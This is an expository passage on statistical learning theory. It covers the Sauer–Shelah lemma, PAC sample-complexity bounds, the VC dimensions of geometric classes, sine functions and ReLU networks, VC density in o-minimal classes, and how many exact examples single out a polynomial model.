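On $n$ points of which no three lie on a line, half-planes produce $n^2 - n + 2$ labellings. That is all 8 for three points, 14 of 16 for four points, and 92 of 1,024 for ten. The Sauer–Shelah lemma describes this change from exponential to polynomial growth for any class with finite VC dimension. For $n \ge V$,

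$$\Pi(n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{V} \binom{n}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{en}{V}\right)^{V}.$$

For half-planes and ten points, the sum is $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$, about twice the true number of labelings. The lemma's bound grows like $n^3$, whereas the true number grows only like $n^2$. The exponent of the true growth is the VC density, which the next section relates to continuous dimensions.

*Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) derives the lemma from Alain Pajor's stronger result that the number of labellings a class produces on a set is at most the number of subsets it shatters, including the empty set. Since the class shatters no subset with more than $V$ points, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with at most $V$ points, which is the sum above.

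Pajor's statement follows by induction on the number of labellings. If there is only one, the empty set is enough. If there are more, some point $x$ gets both labels, and we split the class into the functions that label $x$ plus and those that label it minus. By induction, each part shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labellings. None of these subsets contains $x$, because $x$ has only one label within each part. If both parts shatter the same subset $T$, it is counted twice, but the whole class then shatters both $T$ and $T \cup \{x\}$, so the bound still holds.

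### How many examples a yes/no class needs

For an infinite class, the growth function can replace the number of functions $N$ in the first section's bound, because a function's training error depends only on the labels it gives to the sample. Its true error also depends on the labels it gives to other points, so proofs compare the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only finitely many points then matter.

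Sutherland obtains an explicit bound in this way. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the function with the lowest training error has a true error that exceeds the best in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V}{n}\left(\log\frac{n}{V} + 1\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

For half-planes, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the two terms are 0.074 and 0.027, so the fitted half-plane's error rate is within about 0.10 of the best one's. If the class could produce all $2^n$ labellings, the first term would be $\sqrt{2\log 2} \approx 1.18$ for every $n$. That bound is useless because two error rates never differ by more than 1.

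The factor $\log(n/V)$ is unnecessary. The sharp result, which *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) calls the "Fundamental Theorem of PAC learning", applies to every class of yes/no functions with finite VC dimension. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In the form given by Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, the sample complexity is, up to constant factors,

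$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ (realisable)}, \qquad \frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ (general)}.$$

Michel Talagrand proved the upper bound for the general case in 1994. The realisable case took longer and, according to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), remained a major open problem for decades until Steve Hanneke found an optimal procedure. His procedure may return a function outside the class. Procedures that must choose from the class can need an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so for them $V/\varepsilon$ is correct only up to that factor.

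In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, joined the two cases. If the best function in the class has true error $e^*$, their procedure has an excess error of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^*\,(V + \log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

When $e^* = 0$, the first term vanishes and the realisable rate remains. The theorem's constant is $2 \times 10^8$, so it shows how the number of examples scales but doesn't help decide how many to collect.

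The lower bounds come from distributions chosen to be hard to learn. Suppose a class shatters a set of $2n$ points. Let the data come from these points with equal probability, and let fair coin flips fix their labels in advance. After $n$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points. It labels the others correctly half the time on average, so its expected error is at least 1/4, even though some function in the class labels every point correctly. A learner therefore needs at least about $V/2$ examples to guarantee a low error. Placing most of the probability on one point makes the others rare, so the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many examples.

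The theorem covers only yes/no functions, and it gives the number of examples needed for the worst distribution. Learning can take far fewer examples on an easier distribution. For example, half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions have $V = 1{,}001$, but if all the data lie on one line, the half-spaces reduce to thresholds in either direction, which have VC dimension 2.

Even a modest restriction on the distribution can make two classes with the same VC dimension $V$ need very different numbers of examples. In November 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied the case where each input has one fixed label but the labelling rule may lie outside the class. The number of examples then also depends on the class's diameter $K$, the largest number of points on which two of its functions disagree. For fixed $\delta$, some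 classes with finite diameter need about $K^{1/3}V^{2/3}/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithms.

The pseudo-dimension of a class of real-valued functions is the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that, for every combination of above and below, some function in the class falls on those sides of the thresholds. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, it equals the VC dimension of the sign of the output (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*).

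### Simple shapes: equal or slightly larger

For many simple classes, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters:

| Class of yes/no functions | Parameters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 |
| Circles in the plane | 3 | 3 |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | 4 |
| Half-spaces in $d$ dimensions | $d + 1$ | $d + 1$ |
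| Triangles in the plane | 6 | 7 |
| Rectangles at any angle | 5 | 7 |
| Sign of $\sin(ax)$ | 1 | infinite |

A half-space in $d$ dimensions is the set where $w \cdot x + b > 0$, so it has $d$ weights and one bias. The real-valued function $w \cdot x + b$ also has $m = d + 1$. Half-spaces shatter the $d + 1$ points made up of the origin and the $d$ points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. For labels $y_0, y_1, \ldots, y_d$, each $1$ or $-1$, setting $b = y_0/2$ and $w_i = y_i$ gives the value $y_0/2$ at the origin and $y_i + y_0/2$ at the $i$-th point, so each value has the sign of its label. Half-spaces cannot shatter $d + 2$ points because, by Radon's theorem, any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing them) overlap, and no half-space can separate overlapping regions. The two cases in the half-plane proof are Radon's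 theorem for $d = 2$.

Triangles in the plane have six parameters but VC dimension 7. In *VC Dimension*, Häusler (2003) places seven points on a circle. Under any plus/minus labeling, the minus points form at most three runs, and each side of a triangle can cut off one run, so some triangle contains exactly the plus points. No set of eight points allows every labeling. If the eight points are the corners of a convex polygon, alternating labels produce four runs of minus points, more than three sides can cut off. Otherwise, one point lies inside the region spanned by the others, and any triangle that contains the others must contain it too, so it cannot be the only minus point.

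A rectangle at any angle has five parameters: two for the centre, two for the side lengths and one for the angle. Counting runs also gives an upper bound on its VC dimension, which is 9 in *Minimum Enclosing Parallelogram with Outliers* (2020). Ten corners of a convex polygon with alternating labels have five separate plus runs, and a rectangle can enclose at most four without including a minus corner. The exact VC dimension is 7, because the right angles between the sides restrict the rectangle further.

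A regular octagon shows how that restriction works. Label two corners that are three steps apart minus and the other six plus. A side can cut off a single corner only if it faces within 22.5 degrees of that corner's direction. The two minus corners are 135 degrees apart, so the sides that cut them off would have to face directions more than 90 and less than 180 degrees apart, and no two sides of a rectangle do. On a regular heptagon, corners three steps apart differ by about 154 degrees, and the tolerance at each corner is about 26 degrees. The range then includes 180 degrees, so two opposite sides can cut off the two corners. Rectangles shatter the seven corners of the heptagon but no set of eight points.

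### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

The functions $f(x) = \sin(ax)$ have one parameter, and their function-space dimension is also 1 because the Jacobian with respect to $a$ has a single column. But the signs of these functions shatter arbitrarily large sets, so their VC dimension is infinite. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) credits the example to Levin and Denker.

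The points are $x_i = 10^{-i}$, that is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Given any labels $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, each $1$ or $-1$, choose

$$a = \pi\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1 - y_i}{2}\,10^i\right).$$

The fraction $(1 - y_i)/2$ is 1 for a minus label and 0 for a plus label, so every digit of $a/\pi$ is 0 or 1, and each digit above the units place encodes one label.

For the labels minus, plus, minus, the formula gives $a = \pi(1 + 10 + 1000) = 1011\pi$. Sine repeats every $2\pi$, so even multiples of $\pi$ drop out:

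- At $x_1 = 0.1$, $ax = 101.1\pi$. Removing $100\pi$ leaves $1.1\pi$, where sine is negative.
- At $x_2 = 0.01$, $ax = 10.11\pi$. Removing $10\pi$ leaves $0.11\pi$, where sine is positive.
- At $x_3 = 0.001$, $ax = 1.011\pi$, where sine is negative.

The same steps work for any number of points. Multiplying $a/\pi$ by $10^{-i}$ moves the digit for the $i$-th label into the units place. The digits to its left contribute a multiple of 10, which is even and has no effect. The digits to its right form a fraction between 0 and 1/9, which is too small to change the sign, so the units digit alone determines the label.

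The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no finite number of examples is enough to guarantee learning for every distribution. For any labeling of the points $10^{-i}$, even a random one, some value of $a$ fits perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the classifier will label the next point correctly.

The result depends on a careful choice of points. Burges shows that the same class cannot shatter four equally spaced points $x, 2x, 3x, 4x$. Let $\theta$ be $ax$ modulo $2\pi$, and suppose the labels are plus, plus, minus, plus. The first two labels require $0 < \theta < \pi/2$, and the third then requires $\theta > \pi/3$. This puts $4\theta$ between $4\pi/3$ and $2\pi$, where sine is negative, so the fourth point cannot be labeled plus.

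The construction also needs $a$ to grow about tenfold with each extra point. If $a$ is at most 100 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, then $\sin(ax)$ changes sign at most 31 times, so it cannot give alternating labels to 33 points, and $V$ is at most 32. More generally, *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) explains that formulas built from elementary functions have finite VC dimension if any sine in them acts only on a bounded interval. Rounding also limits $V$, because a 64-bit parameter has at most $2^{64}$ values, and a class of $2^{64}$ functions cannot shatter more than 64 points.

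### Neural networks

Ordinary neural networks lie between half-spaces and the sine class, because their VC dimension is finite but can be much larger than $p$. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers is at most a constant times $pL\log p$ and at least a constant times $pL\log(p/L)$. These bounds agree up to a constant unless the depth is almost as large as the number of parameters. If each neuron outputs only yes or no, the VC dimension is at most of order $p\log p$, whatever the depth.

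Depth raises the VC dimension because extra layers can extract several labels stored as binary digits in one weight. For example, the weight 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. Doubling it gives 1.25, and the whole part, 1, is the first digit after the point. Removing the whole part and doubling again gives 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Doubling once more gives 1, so the third digit is 1. A few ReLU layers can carry out each step, and the same layers work for every stored number.

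A network can store $J$ numbers with $K$ binary digits each in its weights, and the input can specify which digit of which number to output. By choosing the $J$ weights, we can make the network reproduce any table of $JK$ labels, so it shatters $JK$ points. The simplest form of Bartlett and colleagues' construction needs $5K + 3$ layers and $J + 32K + 2$ parameters. With 10,000 numbers of ten digits, that is 53 layers and 10,322 parameters, and the network shatters 100,000 points. Since the function-space dimension $m$ is at most the parameter count $p$, the VC dimension is at least 9.6 times $m$.

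The sine class also stores labels in the digits of a number, but a single sine can read any number of digits. Reading the last of $K$ binary digits requires a function that switches between 0 and 1 about $2^K$ times. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and Bartlett and colleagues bound the number of pieces, so for a ReLU network $K$ is at most of order $L\log(p/L)$.

The upper bound on the VC dimension comes from counting labellings. For $n$ fixed inputs, the weight space divides into regions within which every neuron stays on or off for each input. Inside a region, the output on each input is a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most $L$. By a classical result, $n$ polynomials of degree $D$ in $p$ variables take at most $2(2enD/p)^p$ combinations of signs when $n \ge p$. Applying this result layer by layer shows that the logarithm of the growth function is at most of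 order $pL\log n$. A shattered set of size $V$ requires $2^V$ labellings, so $V$ is at most of order $pL\log V$, and therefore at most of order $pL\log p$.

The known bounds for sigmoid networks, whose activation is a smooth S-shaped curve, are much larger. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) quotes a general upper bound of order $p^2k^2$ for $k$ neurons. The true VC dimension may be smaller. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) attributes such gaps to the likely limits of current mathematics, since exact counting is harder for these activations. A much smaller bound, of order $p$ up to logarithms, holds for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and bounded whole-number inputs.

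### What the bound requires for one network

Consider a ReLU network that decides whether an MNIST image shows a particular digit. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, so

$$p = 785 \cdot 1000 + 1001 \cdot 1000 + 1001 = 1{,}787{,}001.$$

The explicit form of the upper bound in Bartlett and colleagues gives a VC dimension of at most 82 million, about 46 per parameter. With that $V$, Sutherland's bound guarantees an excess error below 0.10 only from about 138 billion examples, while MNIST has 60,000. The network's true VC dimension may be well below 82 million, but even if it were only the parameter count $p$, the bound would require about 3 billion examples.

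With 60,000 examples, the bound is far above 1, so it gives no information. For a similar bound with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Burges calculated that the allowed gap between training and true error exceeds 1 when $V$ exceeds $0.37n$. Bounds of this kind become informative only with several examples per unit of VC dimension.

Better constants would not solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues recall that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. If the labels are coin flips, every function has a true error of 50%, but the fitted network has a training error near zero. A bound that depends only on $n$, $V$ and $\delta$ is the same for every distribution, so for a network that can fit random labels on $n$ examples, it must allow a gap of about 0.5 between training and true error. It must allow the same gap for correctly labelled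 images, even though the network may misclassify only a few per cent of new ones.

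## What the continuous dimension implies about shattering

The function-space dimension $m$ by itself sets no upper or lower limit on the VC dimension $V$. The model $\sin(ax)$ has $m = 1$ and infinite $V$. The model $e^{ax+b}$ has $m = 2$, but its output is always positive, so its sign labels every point plus and $V = 0$. Several theorems do link $m$ and $V$, and they differ mainly in their conditions on the model.

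### Linear function spaces

Suppose the function space is an $m$-dimensional vector space, so its functions are exactly the weighted sums of $m$ fixed functions. Richard Dudley proved that if positive outputs mean plus and all others mean minus, the VC dimension $V$ is exactly $m$.

Because the $m$ fixed functions are linearly independent, there are $m$ inputs at which their values form an invertible matrix. For any choice of values at those inputs, some function in the space takes them. Every combination of signs is therefore possible, which proves the lower bound.

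For the upper bound, take any $m + 1$ inputs $x_0, \ldots, x_m$. The lists of outputs $(f(x_0), \ldots, f(x_m))$ fill at most $m$ of the $m + 1$ available dimensions, so there are weights $c_0, \ldots, c_m$, not all zero, with

$$c_0 f(x_0) + c_1 f(x_1) + \cdots + c_m f(x_m) = 0$$

for every $f$ in the space. If none of the weights is positive, reverse all their signs. Now label an input plus if its weight is positive and minus otherwise. A function with this labelling would make every term with a positive weight positive and no term negative, so the sum could not be zero. The space therefore shatters no set of $m + 1$ points. For half-spaces, the inputs with positive and negative weights are the two groups in Radon's theorem.

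The theorem covers many classes besides half-spaces. Polynomials of degree at most $r$ in $d$ variables form a vector space of dimension $\binom{d+r}{r}$, so their VC dimension is also $\binom{d+r}{r}$. Lecture notes from UC Irvine credit this case to Anthony (1995). For quadratic curves in the plane, the VC dimension is 6. The theorem also holds if every function is one fixed function plus a member of the vector space. For example, the inside of a circle with centre $c$ and radius $\rho$ is the set where $-|x|^2 + 2c \cdot x + (\rho^2 - |c|^2)$ is positive. This is the fixed function $-|x|^2$ plus a linear function with a constant term. Linear functions with a constant term have three coefficients in the plane, so $V = 3$ for circles.

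Two of the redundant networks from earlier, with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, also have linear function spaces. The sign of the output has VC dimension 100 for the linear network and 5,050 for the squared network. A worst-case estimate of sample size based on each network's 101,000 parameters would therefore be twenty times too large for the squared network.

With only 10 hidden neurons, the squared network no longer has a linear function space, because it computes quadratic forms whose matrices have rank at most 10, and the sum of two such matrices can have rank 20. Dudley's theorem still gives $V \le 5{,}050$, because the functions lie inside the space of all quadratic forms. But $m$ is 955, and the theorem does not determine whether $V$ is closer to 955 or 5,050.

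### Lower bounds from moving the boundary

For nonlinear models, we can sometimes find a lower bound on $V$ by considering small changes to the parameters. Suppose that for some setting $w$, $f_w$ is zero at $k$ inputs, so they lie on the boundary between the two labels, and that the Jacobian on these inputs has rank $k$. By the inverse function theorem, small changes to the parameters can then move the $k$ outputs to any sufficiently small values, including any combination of signs. The class therefore shatters the $k$ inputs, and $V \ge k$.

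The pseudo-dimension allows each input its own threshold, so the inputs need not lie on the decision boundary. Suppose that at some parameter setting the Jacobian has rank $m$ on $m$ inputs, and the model's output varies smoothly with the parameters nearby. Using the current output at each input as its threshold then shows that the pseudo-dimension is at least $m$. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) gives a similar bound for local versions of these quantities at a single parameter setting.

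For the VC dimension, every threshold is zero, so a lower bound needs a condition on the decision boundary. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1995), in *Lower Bounds on the VC Dimension of Smoothly Parameterized Function Classes*, proposed a condition that looks easy to check. If the parameter space contains a $k$-dimensional manifold (a smooth surface), and every parameter setting on it gives a different decision boundary, then $V \ge k$. They applied this to two-layer networks with smooth activations and concluded that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

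The theorem was wrong. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson wrote in their *Correction* (1997) that the proof fails and that "there is no such relationship" under the conditions they had stated. Erlich, Chazan and colleagues proved a similar theorem in *Lower Bound on VC-Dimension by Local Shattering* (1997), published in the same issue of *Neural Computation*. Their theorem could replace the earlier one in its original applications and in many other practical cases. It too bounds $V$ from below by the dimension of a manifold of settings with distinct decision boundaries.

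Such theorems depend on how the boundary is defined. The function $-(x - w)^2$ is never positive, so for every $w$ the classifier labels every point minus. But the function is zero only at $x = w$, so if we defined the boundary as its set of zeros, these identical classifiers would all have different boundaries.

For networks with the S-shaped activation tanh, Lee and colleagues gave a new proof that $V$ is at least proportional to $p$. The bound holds even if all the parameters must be arbitrarily small, so limiting their size does not, on its own, bring the VC dimension below the order of $p$.

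The theorem of Erlich and colleagues also narrows the range of possible VC dimensions for the squared network with 10 neurons. Multiplying a function by a positive number does not change its sign, so one of the 955 directions does not move the decision boundary. The other 954 do, because a quadratic form that takes both positive and negative values is determined by its zeros, up to a constant factor. The VC dimension is therefore between 954 and 5,050.

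### Counting sign patterns

The upper bound for ReLU networks came from counting the sign patterns that $n$ fixed inputs can produce as the parameters vary. The same method works for other classes built from polynomials.

With a single parameter, the count is simple. If every output is a polynomial of degree at most $D$ in the parameter, each one is zero at no more than $D$ values. Together the outputs cut the parameter line into at most $nD + 1$ intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. Leaving aside the division points themselves, there are at most $nD + 1$ labellings, far fewer than $2^n$ when $n$ is large. With $p$ parameters, surfaces take the place of the division points, and the classical bound on sign patterns applies. In the form that Warren proved in 1968, it limits the number of patterns without zeros, for $n \ge p$, to

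$$\left(\frac{4eDn}{p}\right)^p.$$

Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, turned this count into a bound on the VC dimension. They allowed the label to depend on $s$ polynomial inequalities, combined by "and", "or" and "not". A set of $V$ inputs then involves at most $sV$ polynomials. Patterns that include zeros replace the 4 in Warren's bound with an 8. If the class shatters the $V$ inputs, it produces $2^V$ labellings, so

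$$2^V \le \left(\frac{8eDsV}{p}\right)^p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V \le p\log_2(8eDs) + p\log_2\frac{V}{p}.$$

If $V/p$ were larger than $8eDs$, the second term would exceed the first, and $V/p$ would be less than $2\log_2(V/p)$. No ratio above 4 satisfies that inequality, and $8e$ is already about 21.7. So $V/p$ is at most $8eDs$, the second term is no larger than the first, and

$$V \le 2p\log_2(8eDs).$$

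A union of ten balls in three-dimensional space has $p = 40$ parameters, because each ball has three coordinates for its centre and one for its radius. Ten inequalities of degree 2 define the union, which gives $V \le 701$. Goldberg and Jerrum note that $V$ is at least the number of parameters here, so it is between 40 and 701.

The logarithm of the degree cannot be removed from the bound in general, because Goldberg and Jerrum constructed classes for which the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In a deep network with polynomial activations, each layer can multiply the degree, so the degree can grow exponentially with depth and its logarithm in proportion to depth. The depth factor $L$ in the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues for ReLU networks has a similar origin. The method behind these bounds does not cover the sine function or encodings that interleave the decimal digits of several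 numbers.

Warren's bound has the parameter count in the exponent, so redundant parameters make it larger. Basu, Pollack and Roy (1996), in *On the number of cells defined by a family of polynomials*, removed them from the exponent. They counted the sign patterns of $n$ polynomials on a variety, a set cut out by polynomial equations. If the variety has dimension $m$ and lies in a space with $q$ coordinates, the count is at most

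$$\binom{n}{m}\,(cD)^q$$

for some fixed constant $c$. Here $D$ also bounds the degree of the polynomial that defines the variety. The number of surrounding coordinates appears only in a factor that does not depend on $n$.

The function space of the squared network with 10 neurons is such a variety. A symmetric $100 \times 100$ matrix has $q = 5{,}050$ independent entries. The matrices of rank at most 10 are those whose $11 \times 11$ submatrices all have determinant zero, and they form a variety of dimension 955. For a fixed input, the output is linear in the matrix entries. So the number of labellings grows no faster than $n^{955}$, although the network has 1,010 parameters.

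However, the refinement does not improve the upper bound on $V$. The constant factor is exponential in 5,050, so solving $2^V \le \binom{V}{955}(cD)^{5050}$ for $V$ gives a weaker bound than the 5,050 from Dudley's theorem. The dimension $m$ controls the exponent of $n$, but the VC dimension also depends on the constant factor.

If the variety is the whole space, the exponent is $q$, and Basu, Pollack and Roy (2006) found in *An asymptotically tight bound on the number of semi-algebraically connected components* that the leading term of the count is $(2D)^q n^q / q!$. For $n$ lines in a plane, this term is $2n^2$. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, they divide the plane into exactly $2n^2 + 1$ pieces, counting regions, line segments and crossing points.

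### VC density

The VC density is the smallest $r$ for which the growth function is bounded by about $n^r$, so it describes the growth for large $n$. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it is at most $V$, and it can be smaller:

| Class | Continuous parameters | VC dimension | VC density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces in $d$ dimensions | $d$ | $d + 1$ | $d$ |
| Unions of $k$ intervals on a line | $2k$ | $2k$ | $2k$ |
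| Triangles in the plane | 6 | 7 | at most 6 |
| Rectangles at any angle | 5 | 7 | at most 5 |
| Sign of $\sin(ax)$ | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The half-space has only $d$ parameters here because rescaling its $d + 1$ numbers does not move the boundary. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I* (Aschenbrenner, Dolich and colleagues, 2011) lists the VC densities of half-spaces and unions of intervals. Its main theorem explains the pattern by showing that, for a large family of classes, the density is at most the number of parameters.

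The condition is that the class is "tame". A collection of functions is o-minimal if every subset of the real line that a finite formula can define using them is a finite union of points and intervals. Formulas built from polynomials and the exponential function meet this condition, as do analytic functions restricted to a bounded interval, so ReLU, tanh and the usual sigmoid are covered. Karpinski and Macintyre proved the density bound for such collections over the real numbers. Wilkie, and later Johnson and Laskowski, proved it for all o-minimal structures, and Aschenbrenner and colleagues extended it to a wider family.

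With one parameter, the proof resembles the count for polynomials. For each input, the parameter values that give the label plus form a finite union of intervals. O-minimality also guarantees that the number of intervals is at most some $K$, which is the same for every input. So $n$ inputs produce at most $2Kn$ endpoints, and the number of labellings grows at most linearly in $n$.

A rectangle at any angle can be described by six numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its two side lengths, and the cosine $u$ and sine $v$ of its angle. Because $u^2 + v^2 = 1$, the possible values form a five-dimensional variety in six-dimensional space. Whether a point lies in the rectangle depends on four polynomial inequalities in these numbers. The bound of Basu and colleagues therefore limits the number of labellings of $n$ points to a constant times $n^5$, whereas the VC dimension of 7 alone would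 allow growth like $n^7$.

In a tame class, the density theorem still holds with $m$ in place of the number of parameters. A formula of the permitted kind can select one setting from each fibre, and the selected settings form finitely many pieces of dimension at most $m$. The number of labellings from each piece grows no faster than $n^m$, so the total grows no faster either. A ReLU network with $h$ hidden neurons and all widths at least two therefore has VC density at most $p - h$.

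VC density also behaves like a dimension when classes are combined. Aschenbrenner and colleagues note that intersecting the sets of two classes gives a class whose density is at most the sum of the two densities. A triangle is an intersection of three half-planes, and half-planes have density 2, so triangles have density at most 6. The VC dimension of the combined class can exceed the sum of the two VC dimensions. A class of density $r$ also contains at most about $(1/\varepsilon)^r$ sets that pairwise disagree on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points, just as an $r$-dimensional cube contains at most about $(1/\varepsilon)^r$ points at distance $\varepsilon$ from one another. In this sense VC density is the combinatorial counterpart of the continuous dimension. The analogy is weaker outside tame classes, where the density need not be a whole number.

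Density and VC dimension differ greatly for the ReLU network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. The network has 10,322 parameters and shatters 100,000 points. Up to that sample size, each extra point can double the number of labellings. The growth is described by a power of $n$, with exponent at most 10,322, only for much larger samples.

Usvyatsov (2019), in *On sample complexity of neural networks*, argued that density should replace VC dimension in estimates of how much data networks need. The number of weights, $p$, is intuitively a network's number of degrees of freedom, but the VC dimension $V$ can be much larger. Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, found networks with continuous activations for which $V$ is at least $p^2$. Since the density is at most $p$, Usvyatsov derived a bound of order $p\log p$ on the amount of data needed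 for a fixed accuracy.

The derivation depends on a constant that can grow with the network. The density theorem bounds the number of labellings by $Cn^p$, where $C$ depends on the architecture. Usvyatsov's simplest result drops $C$, which the theorem does not justify. A second result keeps an unspecified constant in front of the sample size. If the VC dimension $V$ is at least $p^2$, the worst distribution requires a number of examples at least proportional to $p^2$, so the constant in the second result must grow at least like $p/\log p$. The VC dimension therefore remains the right measure for a guarantee that covers every distribution, even when the density is much smaller.

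### Some sets or almost all sets

The worst distribution puts the data on a set that the class shatters, and such a set may be very unusual. Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* compares the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set the class shatters, with two stricter quantities. The first is the largest size at which the class can shatter every set after an arbitrarily small movement of its points. The second is the largest size at which the class shatters every set as it stands. For half-planes these numbers are 3, 3 and 2, because half-planes shatter every three-point set except those on a line.

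The gap can be very large in neural networks. Consider a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons that each output yes or no. It has 786,001 parameters, and a lower bound by Eric Baum, which Sontag cites, implies that it shatters some set of 784,000 points. Sontag showed that it shatters every set of 1,001 points. But it cannot shatter 1,002 points on a line, because its output along the line is a step function with at most 1,000 jumps, and alternating labels would require 1,001 sign changes.

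*Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) bounds the intermediate quantity by the parameter count. For certain classes of analytic functions with $p$ parameters, there is an open set of samples of $2p + 2$ points that the class cannot shatter. Any sufficiently small movement of the points leaves a sample in this set, so the set has positive volume among all samples of that size. To shatter sets arbitrarily close to every set of $k$ points, such a class therefore needs at least $(k - 1)/2$ parameters. The paper also proves a slightly weaker result for piecewise-analytic functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

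Sontag's theorem establishes only that, among sets of more than $2p + 1$ points, the unshattered ones have positive volume. The shattered ones can have positive volume too. If a network's output is continuous and strictly positive or negative at every point of a shattered set, its signs stay the same when the points move slightly, so the network also shatters all nearby sets. The 100,000 points shattered by the network with 10,322 parameters are an example, since $2p + 1$ is only 20,645. Cranmer's *Multivariate Analysis from a Statistical Point of View*, a paper for particle physicists, therefore goes further than the theorem when it describes shattered sets of this size as "measure zero in general".

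Cranmer suggested that $2p + 1$ might be more relevant than the VC dimension, because the known upper bound on the VC dimension, of order $p^4$, was far larger than a typical training sample in particle physics. The networks then common in the field had 100 to 1,000 parameters, so the bound allowed a VC dimension as high as $10^{12}$, while a typical sample had $10^5$ events. But Sontag's theorem does not limit the share of samples that a network can shatter, so it does not justify replacing the VC dimension with $2p + 1$.

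The sine class shows why theorems of this kind need a condition on the functions. If Sontag's bound applied to $\sin(ax)$, which has one parameter, there would be an open set of four-point samples that the class could not shatter. Instead, it shatters almost every finite set. Call numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ rationally independent if a whole-number combination of them is zero only when all its coefficients are zero. By Kronecker's theorem, as $a$ varies over the real numbers, the angles $ax_1, \ldots, ax_n$ then come arbitrarily close to any chosen combination of angles, so their sines take every pattern of signs. Sets that are not rationally independent satisfy at least one of countably many linear equations, each of which defines a set of zero volume. They include the four equally spaced points that Burges showed the class cannot shatter.

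Sine is analytic everywhere, so analyticity alone cannot be the condition. The missing property is tameness, because for a fixed input the values of $a$ that give the label plus form infinitely many separate intervals, which cannot happen in an o-minimal structure.

If $a$ is restricted to values between 0 and 100, and inputs to values between 0 and 1, the VC density is at most 1, the number of parameters. For each non-zero input, $\sin(ax)$ is zero at no more than 31 positive values of $a$. For $n$ inputs, these values divide the range of $a$ into at most $31n + 1$ intervals, and the labelling is constant within each one. Counting the division points and $a = 0$ as well, there are at most $62n + 2$ labellings. This limit grows linearly with $n$, which gives the bound on the VC density. Shattering ten points would need 1,024 labellings, but at most 622 are possible, so the VC dimension is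 at most 9. This is smaller than the previous section's limit of 32 on $V$.

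## How many exact examples single out one function

VC dimension measures how many examples are needed to learn a class of functions from yes/no labels under the worst distribution. When a model's outputs are numbers and the training data contain no errors, each example carries more information. Under certain conditions, the number of examples needed to single out one function is then almost exactly the function-space dimension $m$.

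### Each example as a hyperplane

Consider one hidden neuron with a squared activation and two inputs, which computes $(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2)^2$. Multiplying out gives

$$q_1x_1^2 + q_2x_1x_2 + q_3x_2^2, \qquad q_1 = v_1^2,\quad q_2 = 2v_1v_2,\quad q_3 = v_2^2.$$

Every quadratic function of this form is a point in a three-dimensional space with coordinates $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. The single neuron's functions all lie on the cone $q_2^2 = 4q_1q_3$, which is two-dimensional, so $m = 2$.

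Each exact example gives a linear equation in these coordinates. If the output at $(1, 0)$ is 1, then $q_1 = 1$, which describes a plane. If the output at $(0, 1)$ is 4, then $q_3 = 4$. The two planes meet in a line that crosses the cone at $q_2 = 4$ and $q_2 = -4$, so two functions fit both examples, $(x_1 + 2x_2)^2$ and $(x_1 - 2x_2)^2$. A third example, with output 9 at $(1, 1)$, gives $q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = 9$, which only the first function satisfies.

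Marchetti and colleagues give this argument for any model with one output that is a polynomial in the inputs and the parameters. Its function space lies in a finite-dimensional vector space of polynomials. Each example restricts the candidates to a hyperplane, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer, and $n$ typical examples remove $n$ dimensions. If the true function belongs to the class, there are three cases:

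- With $n < m$, infinitely many functions in the class fit the examples.
- With $n = m$, finitely many fit, and their number is at most the degree of the function space.
- With $n > m$, only the true function fits.

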